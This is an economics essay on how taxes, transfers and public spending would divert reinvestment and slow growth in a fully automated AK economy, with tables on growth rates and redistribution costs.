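# Taxes, transfers and reinvestment in a fully automated economy

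## The question and the economics it rests on

In a fully automated economy, machines can produce every important good or a close substitute for it, so human labour no longer limits output. Such an economy could grow very fast, because its machines can build more machines. Its growth rate depends on how output is split between new machines and consumption. Owners, voters and governments will probably disagree about that split, and many of the people it affects will have no wages to live on.

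Suppose an economy produces 100 units of net output in a year, which is what remains after replacing worn-out machines. The owners of the machines plan to invest 80 units in new machines and spend 20 on themselves. The government then taxes them 30 units to pay for incomes, nursing care, schools and police. If the owners cut their own spending by 10 units and their investment by 20, new machines get 60 units instead of 80. The 30-unit tax therefore causes a diversion of only 20 units, where diversion means output that people consume because of a tax, transfer or public programme and that someone would otherwise have invested.

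How large could such claims become, and how much investment would each kind displace? Would losing that investment stop very fast growth, slow it, or only delay it by a few years?

### How output is divided today

Output is everything an economy produces in a year, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). People consume some of it, as meals, haircuts or hospital care, and invest the rest in capital, the buildings, machines and software that help produce later output. Capital wears out or becomes obsolete (depreciation), so part of each year's investment only maintains the existing capital stock. The reinvested share, *s*, is the fraction of net output (output minus depreciation) that enlarges the stock. In the example above, the tax lowers *s* from 80% to 60%.

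Americans today reinvest very little in this sense. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that they consume about four fifths of what they produce and that most of their investment replaces worn-out capital. Official data support both estimates. The table below uses series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Consumption comes from *Personal Consumption Expenditures* and *Government consumption expenditures*, total investment from *Gross domestic investment*, and the split between replacement and new capital from *Consumption of Fixed Capital* and *Net domestic investment*.

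| Use of output, United States, 2025 | Trillion dollars | Per $100 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 21.0 | 66 |
| Government consumption | 4.2 | 13 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | 5.1 | 16 |
| Adding to capital | 1.5 | 5 |

The total slightly exceeds GDP because the United States imports more than it exports. Without replacement spending, the reinvested share is about 6%.

A government can change that split substantially. US household consumption fell from 72% of GDP in 1939 to 48% in 1944 as the country armed for war, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*. By 1947 it was back near 65%.

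US taxes were 25.2% of GDP in 2023, which ranked the country 32nd of the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (OECD, *Revenue Statistics 2024*, 2024). Public spending is well above that (EconoFact, *How Does the U.S. Tax System Stack Up?*, 2026), and borrowing covers the gap. In 2024 the OECD average was 34.1%, with a range from 18.3% in Mexico to 45.2% in Denmark (OECD, 2025). These figures don't show how much money is diverted from investment. A country can tax heavily without investing much less, because a good deal of tax money comes out of wages that the earners would have spent anyway and goes to pensioners or patients who spend it instead.

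Wages are also how most people get their share of output. The US labour share, the fraction of output that workers receive as pay, was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Fortune, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.9%, according to GDN Online. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, and ownership is far more concentrated than pay. Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, while the richest 1% hold 54% of the public stock owned by households.

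Full automation would push labour's share of income towards zero. Most people would lose their main income, and governments would lose one of their main tax bases. Higher revenue from labour taxes drove OECD tax takes to their 2024 record. Without that income, people and governments would both have to draw on what machines produce.

### Why extra machines need workers today

If investment makes a country richer, why do Americans put only one dollar in twenty into additional capital? Trammell and Patel explain that a third hammer adds less than the first two because the person using them has only two hands. Binder similarly argues that more factories would be of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them or operate the machines they produced.

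Labour is probably the only important input that an economy cannot scale up as it grows, according to *Explosive Growth from AI*, an overview by the AI research group Epoch AI. More spending produces more buildings and machines, but the number of workers depends on the birth rate. Rich countries have got around the shortage by making each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts that improvement at roughly 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

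The French economist Thomas Piketty gave a different account of the past in 2013, arguing that capital has long been able to stand in for labour, so owners could keep accumulating it without driving down their returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong, and their evidence is fairly strong. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which would be an odd priority if labour were not the scarce input. And if machines could have multiplied without workers, better technology should have kept raising the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for a very long time.

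### Growth from capital alone

Once machines can do the work, the hands multiply along with the hammers. Economists describe the result with an AK economy, a model in which output is proportional to capital alone:

*Y* = *AK*

*Y* is output, *K* is the stock of capital, and *A* is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, however many there already are. Since machines are part of output, Trammell and Korinek read *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital can grow on its own as long as that number exceeds the rate at which machines wear out.

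People can still work in such an economy. Trammell and Korinek start from *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, where *L* is the number of workers and *B* is what each produces unaided. If machines and people each make 50 units at first, labour's share is one half. After the machine stock has grown tenfold, machines make 500 units and people still make 50, so labour's share falls to 9%. Workers are as productive as before, but their contribution becomes negligible relative to that of the machines, and the economy behaves almost as if *Y* = *AK*.

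The question depends on how this changes the effect of a fall in saving. Suppose that in today's economy, Americans permanently halved the share of output they invest. Capital and output would grow more slowly for some years. But with fewer machines per worker, each machine would be more useful, and less investment would be needed to replace worn-out machines. Eventually the smaller flow of investment would be enough to keep the capital stock growing in step with technology, and growth would return to its old rate. In the standard textbook model, long-run income varies with the saving rate raised to the power *α*/(1 − *α*), where *α* is capital's share of income. With *α* at one third, roughly its historical value, that power is one half, so the loss from halving the saving rate would be serious but would level off at about 29% of what income would have been.

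An AK economy has no such recovery. Machines do not become more useful when there are fewer of them, because no shortage of workers was holding them back. Halve the reinvested share and capital grows half as fast, this decade and every later one, so the loss keeps compounding. Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing capital would be much more inefficient under full automation than it is now, since a lower saving rate would then lower the growth rate itself. (They would still do it, because they see hardly any other way to limit inequality.)

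A pure AK economy is a limiting case, because the supply of land and minerals does not grow. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at just under 5%. If that share stayed at 5% and capital earned the other 95%, the textbook model would apply again, and in the very long run saving would affect only the level of income, not its growth rate. But the power in the formula would be 0.95/0.05, or 19, so halving the saving rate would eventually leave output lower by a factor of about 500,000. That gap would take many decades to open, so over any period that a voter or finance minister might care about, the effect would be practically the same as slower growth.

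*A* could also rise if machines get better at building machines. Growth would then speed up from year to year, so treating *A* as constant is the cautious assumption.

### What counts as explosive growth

Explosive growth means output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the historical rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it more exactly as annual world output exceeding 130% of its previous peak. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds after a disaster.

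For comparison, US output has grown by an average of 3.1% a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 4.3% for that quarter. An economy growing at 3.1% a year doubles in just under 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in a little over two and a half years and is nearly fourteen times its original size after ten.

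Erdil and Besiroglu mean output as statistical agencies would record it, whereas Binder counts physical output. He does not convert it into GDP because the prices he would need would collapse once machines made nearly everything. His estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year therefore refers to the output of things like steel, electricity and robots. Measured GDP might well grow more slowly, particularly if people kept spending heavily on services that only humans can provide.

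### The premise, and who doubts it

All of this presupposes full automation. Trammell and Patel set two conditions for it. It must be technically feasible to automate the production of every good and service, or of a close substitute for it, and capital must be abundant. People could still work, and wages could even be high, but production would no longer depend on workers.

Some economists doubt that this will happen, or that it will happen soon. Binder complains that most of them avoid the question by denying the premise. His example is a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate, which estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade. Binder thinks the estimate depends on assuming that AI would stay as capable as it was in 2023, and AI has improved considerably since then.

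A better reason for doubt is that a few essential tasks might resist automation and hold back everything else. Epoch AI's overview says that if a quarter of tasks stayed with humans and the rest depended heavily on them, explosive growth might never happen. Binder replies that workers freed from the automated tasks can move to the ones that remain. If humans had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. His arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the fraction of tasks left to humans. If that were a quarter, the same reasoning gives only a fourfold expansion, which at 30% growth a year would last little more than five years.

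Customers might also insist on human childminders, athletes or priests. Trammell and Patel argue that this matters only if people shift their spending towards the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. It is hard to know in advance whether they would.

Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 25% chance of full automation of human work by 2058 and a 50% chance by just after 2100. Many of the researchers would presumably name an earlier date now, because AI systems have since begun to prove long-open problems in mathematics. Erdil and Besiroglu, also writing in 2023, thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even.

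### What the claims could do to growth

Assume the premise holds in the earlier example of an economy with 100 units of net output. Growth would stop altogether only if people consumed all 100, since the machines would then produce only enough to replace themselves. If people consumed more than 100, the capital stock would shrink.

Growth could instead continue at a much slower pace. This is the danger with an indexed transfer, which the law sets as a constant share of output or capital income. A transfer that diverts 30% of net output this year diverts 30% in every later year, however rich the economy becomes, and growth stays slower for as long as the transfer lasts. Whether growth is still explosive depends on how fast the economy could have grown if it had reinvested everything.

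With a fixed floor, the government instead promises each person a constant real amount, such as enough for a decent life. This might cost 30 of the economy's 100 units of output today, but only 3% of output once the economy makes 1,000 units, if the population has not grown. Growth is slower at first but approaches the rate it would have had without the transfer, so the economy reaches any given size some years late.

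Growth might also hardly change. If the owners paid the whole levy out of money they would have spent on themselves, diversion would be zero and the number of machines would grow as before. In the example they could not fully do this, because the levy was 30 units and they had planned to consume only 20. The more of their income the owners plan to reinvest, the smaller a levy must be to leave investment unchanged.

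## How the reinvested share of output sets the growth rate

The harm from diversion depends on how much growth each reinvested share of output produces, which in an AK economy can be calculated with one multiplication.

Output is *AK*, and if wear destroys a fraction *δ* of the capital each year, net output is (*A* − *δ*)*K*. If people reinvest a share *s* of that, the capital stock grows by *s*(*A* − *δ*)*K* a year, and dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

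*g* = *s* × g*, where g* = *A* − *δ*

Output grows at the same rate as capital, so an economy that reinvests everything grows at g*, the maximum growth rate.

Many published statistics count gross investment, which includes the replacement of worn-out machines. If *i* is the share of gross output that people invest, the growth rate is *iA* − *δ*. Halving *i* more than halves growth, because the same fraction of machines still wears out each year. With *A* = 0.878 and *δ* = 0.09, investing all gross output gives the maximum growth rate of 0.788 a year, investing half gives 0.349, and investing a quarter gives 0.130. Growth stops when people invest about 10%, and the capital stock shrinks if they invest less.

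### How fast machines could copy themselves

The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimate of g*. Binder bases his estimate on a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses the US government's input-output tables of what each industry buys from every other.

The method is easiest to see in an economy with a single product. Suppose making $1 of it a year requires a stock of machines worth 57 cents, wears out 5 cents' worth of them and uses up 50 cents' worth of the product as material. After replacing both, 45 cents is left. If all of it becomes new machines, the stock grows by 45/57, or about 79% a year.

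Binder does the same for 398 industries at once, each with its own materials, equipment and wear. He looks for the highest rate at which all of them can expand together without any running short. The economy that grows at that rate has a different mix of industries from the United States today. Construction makes up 19.5% of its output instead of 4.7%, and machinery 17.1% instead of 1.1%. Shifting to that mix would take several years.

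He assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 production methods, that there is no foreign trade, and that robots and data centres replace all workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost around the clock, does the job of about four full-time employees. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling, and does the mental work of about 130 workers. The estimate of 130 workers is very uncertain, because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, g* at emergency utilization falls only from 0.79 to 0.46.

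"Emergency utilization" is a Census Bureau measure of what plants could produce if they ran day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance. Binder's main estimate, which uses this measure, is 0.788 a year. The estimate is 0.56 at plants' current operating hours and 1.26 with no stops. He expects robot factories to fall between 0.788 and 1.26.

Other rich countries look similar. Using coarser data, and treating labour as free, Binder gets rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. (He sets aside much higher results for Ireland and the United Kingdom as faults in the data.)

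*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that growth far above 3% a year is doubtful because rich countries find it very hard to sustain even that rate. This is a reasonable starting point, but the record comes from economies that could not manufacture workers, so it is weak evidence about one that can. A more specific worry is that industry-wide averages can hide a slow step, such as making the most advanced chip-making machines. Binder's number is best read as an engineering estimate that nobody has been able to check against a real economy.

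### What each share buys

The table applies g* = 0.788 to several reinvested shares. Binder's rates compound continuously, meaning that new machines immediately start building more machines, so a rate of 0.788 makes output grow by 120% over a year. The last row uses the US share for 2025, calculated more precisely using the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Net domestic product* (2026).

| Reinvested share | Rate per year | Growth over one year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
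|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.788 | 120% | 11 months | 2,640 |
| 80% | 0.630 | 88% | 13 months | 547 |
| 50% | 0.394 | 48% | 21 months | 51 |
| 33⅓% | 0.263 | 30% | 32 months | 14 |
| 5.9% (US, 2025) | 0.046 | 4.7% | 15 years | 1.6 |

Binder's essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which corresponds to a slightly higher g* of 0.83.

Explosive growth requires people to reinvest about a third of net output. At today's reinvestment share, a fully automated economy would grow by less than 5% a year, so full automation is not enough for explosive growth unless people also consume a smaller share of output. That rate is not far from recent US growth, but the resemblance is a coincidence, because today's growth comes largely from better technology and additional workers, and the model includes neither.

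The growth rate at today's share depends somewhat on which share is held constant. Gross investment is about 21% of US output, and most of it replaces worn-out capital. In an automated economy, capital would produce far more relative to its own wear, so replacement would take a smaller part of the same 21%. With the values of *A* and *δ* used above, growth would be about 10% a year, which is far from explosive. The investment figures date from April 2026. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced a revision for that September, but only an enormous revision would change this conclusion.

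The one-third threshold, on the other hand, is sensitive to g*. Growth of 30% over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.262, so the share required is 0.262 divided by g*. Binder's variants, all at emergency utilization, give very different answers:

| Assumptions | g* per year | Share needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production methods redesigned for cheap robot labour | 1 to 2 | 26% to 13% |
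| 2017 methods | 0.788 | 33% |
| 2017 methods, costlier energy and mining, construction delays | 0.59 | 44% |
| 2017 methods, all electricity from nuclear plants | 0.50 | 52% |
| 2017 methods, all electricity from solar panels and batteries | 0.45 | 58% |
| 2017 methods, mining needs ten times as much capital | 0.32 | 82% |

The top row comes from Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Factories without people need no offices, driver cabs or payroll departments. Since robot labour would be cheap, they could also return to older methods that use more labour and less equipment. Binder calculates that the US maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because industry replaced workers with expensive machines. A steel mill from 1947 would therefore be a better model for a robot economy than one from 2017. Some of this is speculative, and he warns that several of the effects are hard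 to measure.

The lower rows matter more for tax policy. Binder thinks metals will be a minor problem, with copper mines needing perhaps two or three times as much capital over the first several doublings. Energy is a more serious problem. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy had to run on solar power at the costs he projects for 2030, people could consume only about 42% of net output before growth fell below 30%, compared with 67% in the main case. A transfer that keeps growth above 30% in the main case could therefore push it below 30% in an economy that runs on solar power.

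### Slowed or merely trimmed?

Suppose an economy reinvests 50% of its output when it could have reinvested 100%. Output then takes exactly twice as long to reach any given level, so a tenfold expansion takes 5.8 years instead of 2.9. The economy still grows very fast, at 48% a year, but after ten years it is about 50 times smaller than it would have been with full reinvestment, and the gap is still widening.

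Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the goal. A country that wants enough output to house and care for everyone will get there a few years late, but one with a hostile neighbour will care about relative size on a given date. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start out equal, with a maximum growth rate of 0.80. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much.

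If one economy reinvests 50% of its net output and another reinvests 80%, and both start at 100 units a year, people in the first initially consume 50 units a year and people in the second consume 20. The second economy grows faster, and its annual consumption overtakes the first's after 3.9 years. After about five and a half years, its total consumption since the start is also higher, and after ten years its annual consumption is more than four times the first's.

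So even people who care only about consumption have a reason to want high investment, as long as they are willing to wait about four years and are confident of getting their share. The second condition is probably harder to meet, because output that belongs to other people may be worth very little to somebody with no wages and no capital, however fast it grows.

### What people would consume without any redistribution

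Taxes and transfers come on top of whatever the owners of capital would have consumed anyway. Economists usually estimate that with a model named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, in which a single household owns everything and chooses how much to save. Its best plan is a growth rate of

*g* = (g* − *ρ*)/*θ*

Here *ρ* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the household values future consumption less than present consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as the household consumes more. If *θ* is 2, a 1% rise in consumption makes one more unit worth about 2% less.

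The formula comes from comparing a unit of consumption today with what it would become if invested. Investment earns g* a year. The household discounts future consumption by *ρ* a year because it is impatient, and by a further *θg* because it will be richer later and additional consumption will mean less to it. It should keep shifting consumption into the future until g* = *ρ* + *θg*, and solving this for *g* gives the formula. A tax on capital income would lower the return savers keep, and therefore the growth rate they choose.

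Dividing *g* by g* gives the reinvested share. With g* = 0.788:

| | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* = 1 | 97% | 87% |
| *θ* = 1.35 | 72% | 65% |
| *θ* = 2 | 49% | 44% |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that published estimates of *θ* that suit this problem run from about 1 to 2. It also cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose mean answer was 1.35 and whose most common answer was 1. Over that range, the household would consume anything from 3% to 56% of net output. Growth is explosive in every cell of the table, but the share of net output that transfers could divert before growth fell below 30% falls from more than 60% at the top left to about 10% at the bottom right.

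Binder's own illustration corresponds to *θ* = 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10%. Growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and people consume a little under half of net output. A discount rate that high could be sensible if people thought there was a serious chance each year of a war, a confiscation or some worse catastrophe, because they might never benefit from what they invested.

He does not put much weight on this. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy. Rivalry between companies or armies could push saving well above what the household would choose, while attractive new consumer goods or a fear of catastrophe could lower it. The Ramsey model also treats everyone as one household, so it leaves out inequality. If a few people own most of the capital, their consumption depends on how much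 they can find to spend money on, which may have little to do with values of *θ* estimated from ordinary earners. The table is a poor forecast, but it is a benchmark for an economy in which distribution is not an issue.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the transition to full automation, treats the choice similarly but in more detail. One imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing hardware, research into better hardware, research into better software, and all other physical capital. The planner also decides how much computing power should train new AI systems and how much should run existing ones. The planner aims to maximize the discounted value of a typical household's consumption, so it invests each unit of output where it will add most to later consumption, and stops when consuming the next unit now would be worth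 more.

Early on, output in *GATE* depends on human workers for the tasks that AI can't do. As investment in computing automates those tasks, the planner can accumulate labour, and the economy gradually begins to behave like an AK economy.

*GATE* also includes a cost of expanding quickly. Installing new capital at a rate *x* relative to the existing stock costs *x* + *ax*²/2, where *a* is roughly the number of years in which the stock can double without serious difficulty. The squared term makes the last units of investment the most expensive, so cutting them reduces growth less. For example, if *a* is one year and wear is ignored, an economy whose maximum growth rate would be 0.788 without the expansion cost grows at 0.60 if it invests all its output and at 0.34 if it invests half. Halving investment therefore reduces growth by 44%, compared with 50% without the expansion cost.

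Construction delays have a similar effect. If every machine takes half a year to install, a one-product version of Binder's model gives growth of 0.59 with full reinvestment and 0.33 with half reinvestment. The simple formula therefore slightly overstates the harm from diversion, at least when investment starts very high.

Like the Ramsey model, *GATE* has no owners, voters or tax collectors. An optional setting accounts for one difference between real investors and the planner, which is that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and so do less of it than would be best for everyone. Another setting makes the planner unsure whether full automation will ever arrive, which also tends to reduce investment. Both suggest that an untaxed market economy would reinvest less than the planner would. Binder's point about rivalry suggests the opposite, and nobody knows which effect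 is larger.

### If machines also get better

So far *A* has been constant, and machines have only become more numerous. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories that are also better than the last. A simple way to write this is

d*K*/d*t* = *sBK*^(1+*φ*)

The left side is how much capital grows per year. *B* is a constant, and *φ* (phi) measures the feedback. Each doubling of capital makes every unit of it 2^*φ* times as productive, a gain of 19% when *φ* = 0.25. If *φ* is zero, this is the AK economy again.

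When *φ* is above zero the growth rate itself keeps rising, and capital becomes infinite at a definite date:

*T* = 1/(*φsBK*₀^*φ*)

where *K*₀ is the capital stock at the start. Such a date is called a singularity. No real economy would get there, since energy, minerals or land would run short first, and the equation is useful only for the period before that happens. What matters here is where *s* appears. The time to the singularity is proportional to 1/*s*, so halving the reinvested share doubles the wait.

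Suppose the maximum growth rate starts at 0.788 and *φ* is 0.25. The singularity then comes after 5.1 years with full reinvestment, 10.2 years with half, and about 87 years at today's US reinvestment share.

A permanent indexed transfer could prevent explosive growth in the AK economy, but would only postpone it in the economy with feedback. If people reinvest only a quarter of net output, the AK economy grows at 22% a year and never faster. With feedback, growth also starts at 22%, but it passes 30% after about five years and keeps accelerating.

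The value of 0.25 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how strong the feedback would be. Erdil and Besiroglu note that increasing returns have produced accelerating growth in the past, and argue that AI could bring them back. That is some reason to expect *φ* to be positive. But new ideas may get harder to find, and a tax that reduced research as well as factory building could weaken the feedback as well as slow it.

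### Does everything hang on constant returns?

One objection to trusting these results is that they assume exactly constant returns to capital, which would be a remarkable coincidence in the real world. An AK economy grows at a constant rate only under that condition. If doubling the capital stock slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually fades. If it slightly more than doubles output, the model runs into a singularity.

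The objection is correct about the very long run, as the earlier example of natural resources earning 5% of income showed. In that example, output is proportional to capital raised to the power 0.95. (*GATE* also allows for this, through an optional input in fixed supply.) With a starting maximum rate of 0.788 and no wear, an economy that reinvests half its output is 18 times smaller after ten years than one that reinvests everything. It is 51 times smaller with exactly constant returns, and about 370 times smaller with a power of 1.05.

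The size of the loss depends on the assumed returns to capital, but the delay does not. In each of these cases, the economy that reinvests half takes exactly twice as long to reach any given size, because *s* multiplies the whole rate of expansion. This holds as long as output depends only on accumulated capital and the reinvested share stays constant.

Explosive growth also doesn't vanish once returns begin to fall. With the power at 0.95, the economy that reinvests half its output grows by more than 30% a year for nearly 22 years, by which time it is more than 800 times its original size. Its tax policy would presumably have changed long before then. An economy that reinvests only a third of its output grows right at the 30% threshold under constant returns and starts just below it under slightly falling returns.

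A scarce input with no good substitute would be a harder problem. The calculation above assumes that machines can replace land or minerals fairly easily, so the fixed input never earns more than 5% of income. If they could not, its share would rise as the economy grew, and returns to capital could fall quickly. Binder's mining figures give some idea of the effect. When extraction needs ten times as much capital as today, an economy that reinvests half its output grows by about 17% a year. When it needs twenty times as much, growth is at most 16.6% a year even if people consume nothing, which is not explosive.

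## How large the claims on output could become

How much a transfer harms growth depends on its initial size and whether it grows with the economy. The US economy in 2025 gives a sense of the starting point, with GDP of about $30.8 trillion and net output of about $25.7 trillion. Dividing net output equally among the roughly 342 million residents would have given each about $75,000.

### Four claims at today's prices

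The smallest of the four claims is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, at the poverty line. The US health department's *2026 Poverty Guidelines Computations* (2026) lists a guideline of $15,960 a year for someone living alone, plus $5,680 for each additional household member. Paying every resident the single-person amount, including children, would cost $5.5 trillion. The total would fall to $3.3 trillion if each of the country's roughly 133 million households received the guideline amount for its size, which is lower per person in larger households because people who live together share expenses such as heating.

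Government consumption, which includes schools, police and the armed forces, was $4.2 trillion. Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes mainly for older people, cost about 9% of GDP, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic. Together with government consumption, that comes to about $7 trillion. Medicaid, other benefits and interest on the public debt would raise the total to more than a third of GDP.

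Replacing all lost wages would cost far more. Korinek and colleagues put labour's share of income at 60%, or about $18.5 trillion. Using the lower official labour share given earlier would make the claim about an eighth smaller. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, considers a lasting collapse of labour income highly unlikely because displaced workers would move into new occupations. That may be right about the next few years, but under full automation machines could do the new jobs too.

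If everyone were entitled to an equal share of all income, their claims would add up to the whole of net output, though not all of it would need to be transferred. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted that the richest 10% would hold 80% of US wealth by 2050 if AI progress were extremely rapid. If all income came from capital and were distributed like that wealth, the richest tenth would receive 80 of every 100 units of income and keep 10 under equal shares, so at least 70 units would have to be transferred.

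| Claim | Trillion dollars a year | Share of GDP | Share of net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty line for each household | 3.3 | 11% | 13% |
| Single-person poverty line for each resident | 5.5 | 18% | 21% |
| Public services and pensions | 7.0 | 23% | 27% |
| All lost wages | 18.5 | 60% | 72% |
| Equal share of all income | 25.7 | 83% | 100% |

These claims overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. Workers pay for much of today's public spending out of their wages. If the government replaced their full pre-tax wages, it could tax those payments to fund the same schools and hospitals. A basic income would also make some existing benefits unnecessary.

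The shares would be smaller if output had already grown a lot by the time machines could do everything. They also measure what people would receive, which may be more than the amount diverted from reinvestment.

### Tabarrok's calculation

Replacing wages looks hopelessly expensive at 60% of GDP, but the percentage falls as the economy grows. The economist Alex Tabarrok calculated how quickly in a 2026 paper, which he presents on his blog in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*

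Labour income is GDP multiplied by labour's share of it, so workers can earn as much as before from a smaller share of a larger economy. Tabarrok supposes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of it. He then looks ten years ahead and asks what transfer would give workers, as a group, the income they would have had without AI. As a share of GDP after *t* years, it is

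transfer = 60% × (1.02/(1 + *g*))^*t* − labour's share

where *g* is the yearly growth rate of GDP per person with AI. If the answer is negative, workers are better off without any transfer. He applies this to three views of the future:

| View | Growth per year | Labour's share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, following Daron Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
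| Optimist, Tabarrok's own view | 4.1% | 51.4% | none |
| Techno-optimist, following Dario Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

Acemoglu is an economist who expects AI to replace few workers profitably, and Amodei is the head of Anthropic. In the last row, ten years of 10% growth make the economy 2.13 times as large as it would have been without AI. About 28.2% of this larger economy is worth as much as 60% of the economy without AI. Workers earn 22.9% of the larger economy, so the gap is 5.3% of GDP.

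Tabarrok finds this result the most surprising of the three, and it's a useful correction to the idea that a collapsing labour share must impoverish workers. But it relies on workers still earning almost a quarter of a much larger economy. Under full automation labour's share could fall to zero, and the same formula then gives much larger transfers:

| Growth per year | After one year | After ten years |
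|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% of GDP | 28% of GDP |
| 30% | 47% of GDP | 5.3% of GDP |

With 10% growth, the transfer after ten years is more than five times Tabarrok's figure. With 30% growth, it falls to 5.3% of GDP, which coincidentally matches his figure. At either growth rate, about half of GDP has to go to former workers in the first year, because the economy has barely had time to grow.

Tabarrok also points out that governments need not raise total taxes by the full amount of the transfer. US federal payroll taxes are about 6% of GDP, and replacing them with a broad consumption tax would shift some of the burden to people who live off capital. A follow-up, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026), calculates that when labour's share is 45%, each dollar moved from labour taxes to consumption taxes saves workers 55 cents. Moving 5% of GDP in taxes would save them 2.75%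 of GDP. This plan is sensible for a partly automated economy, but a fully automated one would have hardly any payroll tax left to cut, so nearly all the compensation would have to come as payments.

### Who loses behind the total

The calculation treats workers as one group, so a nurse's pay rise can cancel out an accountant's lost job. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and total labour income is almost unchanged. But people in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals and office staff, together earn 31% less, while everyone else's wages rise by about a third.

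Tabarrok's formula would require no transfer here. Keeping cognitive workers' total income at its earlier level would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues call unprecedented as a response to technological change. They also describe a worse case, in which AI replaces many workers without making production much cheaper and capital is slow to expand. GDP is then only 7.2% higher, and compensating the cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

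Tabarrok replies that much of the adjustment happens without anyone changing jobs, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. He adds that governments have found large sums quickly before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners roughly 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery. Those examples show that governments can pay, but the first was temporary and the second was a single settlement with a politically powerful group. Neither committed a government to paying even 9% of GDP a year indefinitely.

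Full automation would change who loses. Few wages would rise to offset the falling ones, so the fall in total wages would be a better guide to what workers lose. The larger differences between workers would be in wealth. A surgeon with a large share portfolio might come out far ahead without compensation, while a cleaner with debts would have nothing. A government could therefore keep everyone out of destitution for much less than the full wage bill, but it would have to decide whether the surgeon's old salary gave her a stronger claim to compensation than the cleaner's.

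### A fixed floor costs time

Tabarrok takes the growth rate as given, but in an AK economy it depends on the transfer.

Suppose the government promises everyone a fixed floor with a total cost of *C* a year. Assume for now that recipients spend all of it and that owners reinvest everything else. The capital stock then grows by whatever net output remains:

d*K*/d*t* = g* × *K* − *C*

If capital starts at *K*₀, the solution is

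*K*(*t*) = *C*/g* + (*K*₀ − *C*/g*) × *e*^(g* × *t*)

The first term, *C*/g*, is the amount of capital whose net output exactly covers the floor. It is as if the government permanently set those machines aside to fund the floor. All the output of the other machines is reinvested, so their number grows at the maximum rate.

If the floor takes half of initial net output, half the machines are set aside to supply it. The other half must double once to match the original stock, and from then on it grows just as the whole economy would have grown with no floor. The floor therefore delays the economy by about one doubling time, or 11 months at g* = 0.788. If the floor takes four fifths, only a fifth of the machines are available for growth, and their number must first increase fivefold, which takes about two years. In general, if *c* is the floor's share of initial net output, the delay approaches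 −ln(1 − *c*)/g*.

If an indexed transfer takes half of net output, the economy grows to 51 times its original size in ten years. If the transfer is instead a fixed floor that costs the same at the start, the economy grows to about 1,320 times its original size. It would grow to about 2,640 times its original size if people consumed nothing.

The table shows how much each claim would reduce growth in either form, starting from the shares of net output in 2025. With no claims, growth would be 120% a year.

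| Claim | Delay if the amount stays fixed | Yearly growth if the share stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty line for each household | 2 months | 99% |
| Single-person poverty line for each resident | 4 months | 86% |
| Public services and pensions | 5 months | 78% |
| All lost wages | 19 months | 25% |
| Equal share of all income, all consumed | growth never starts | 0% |

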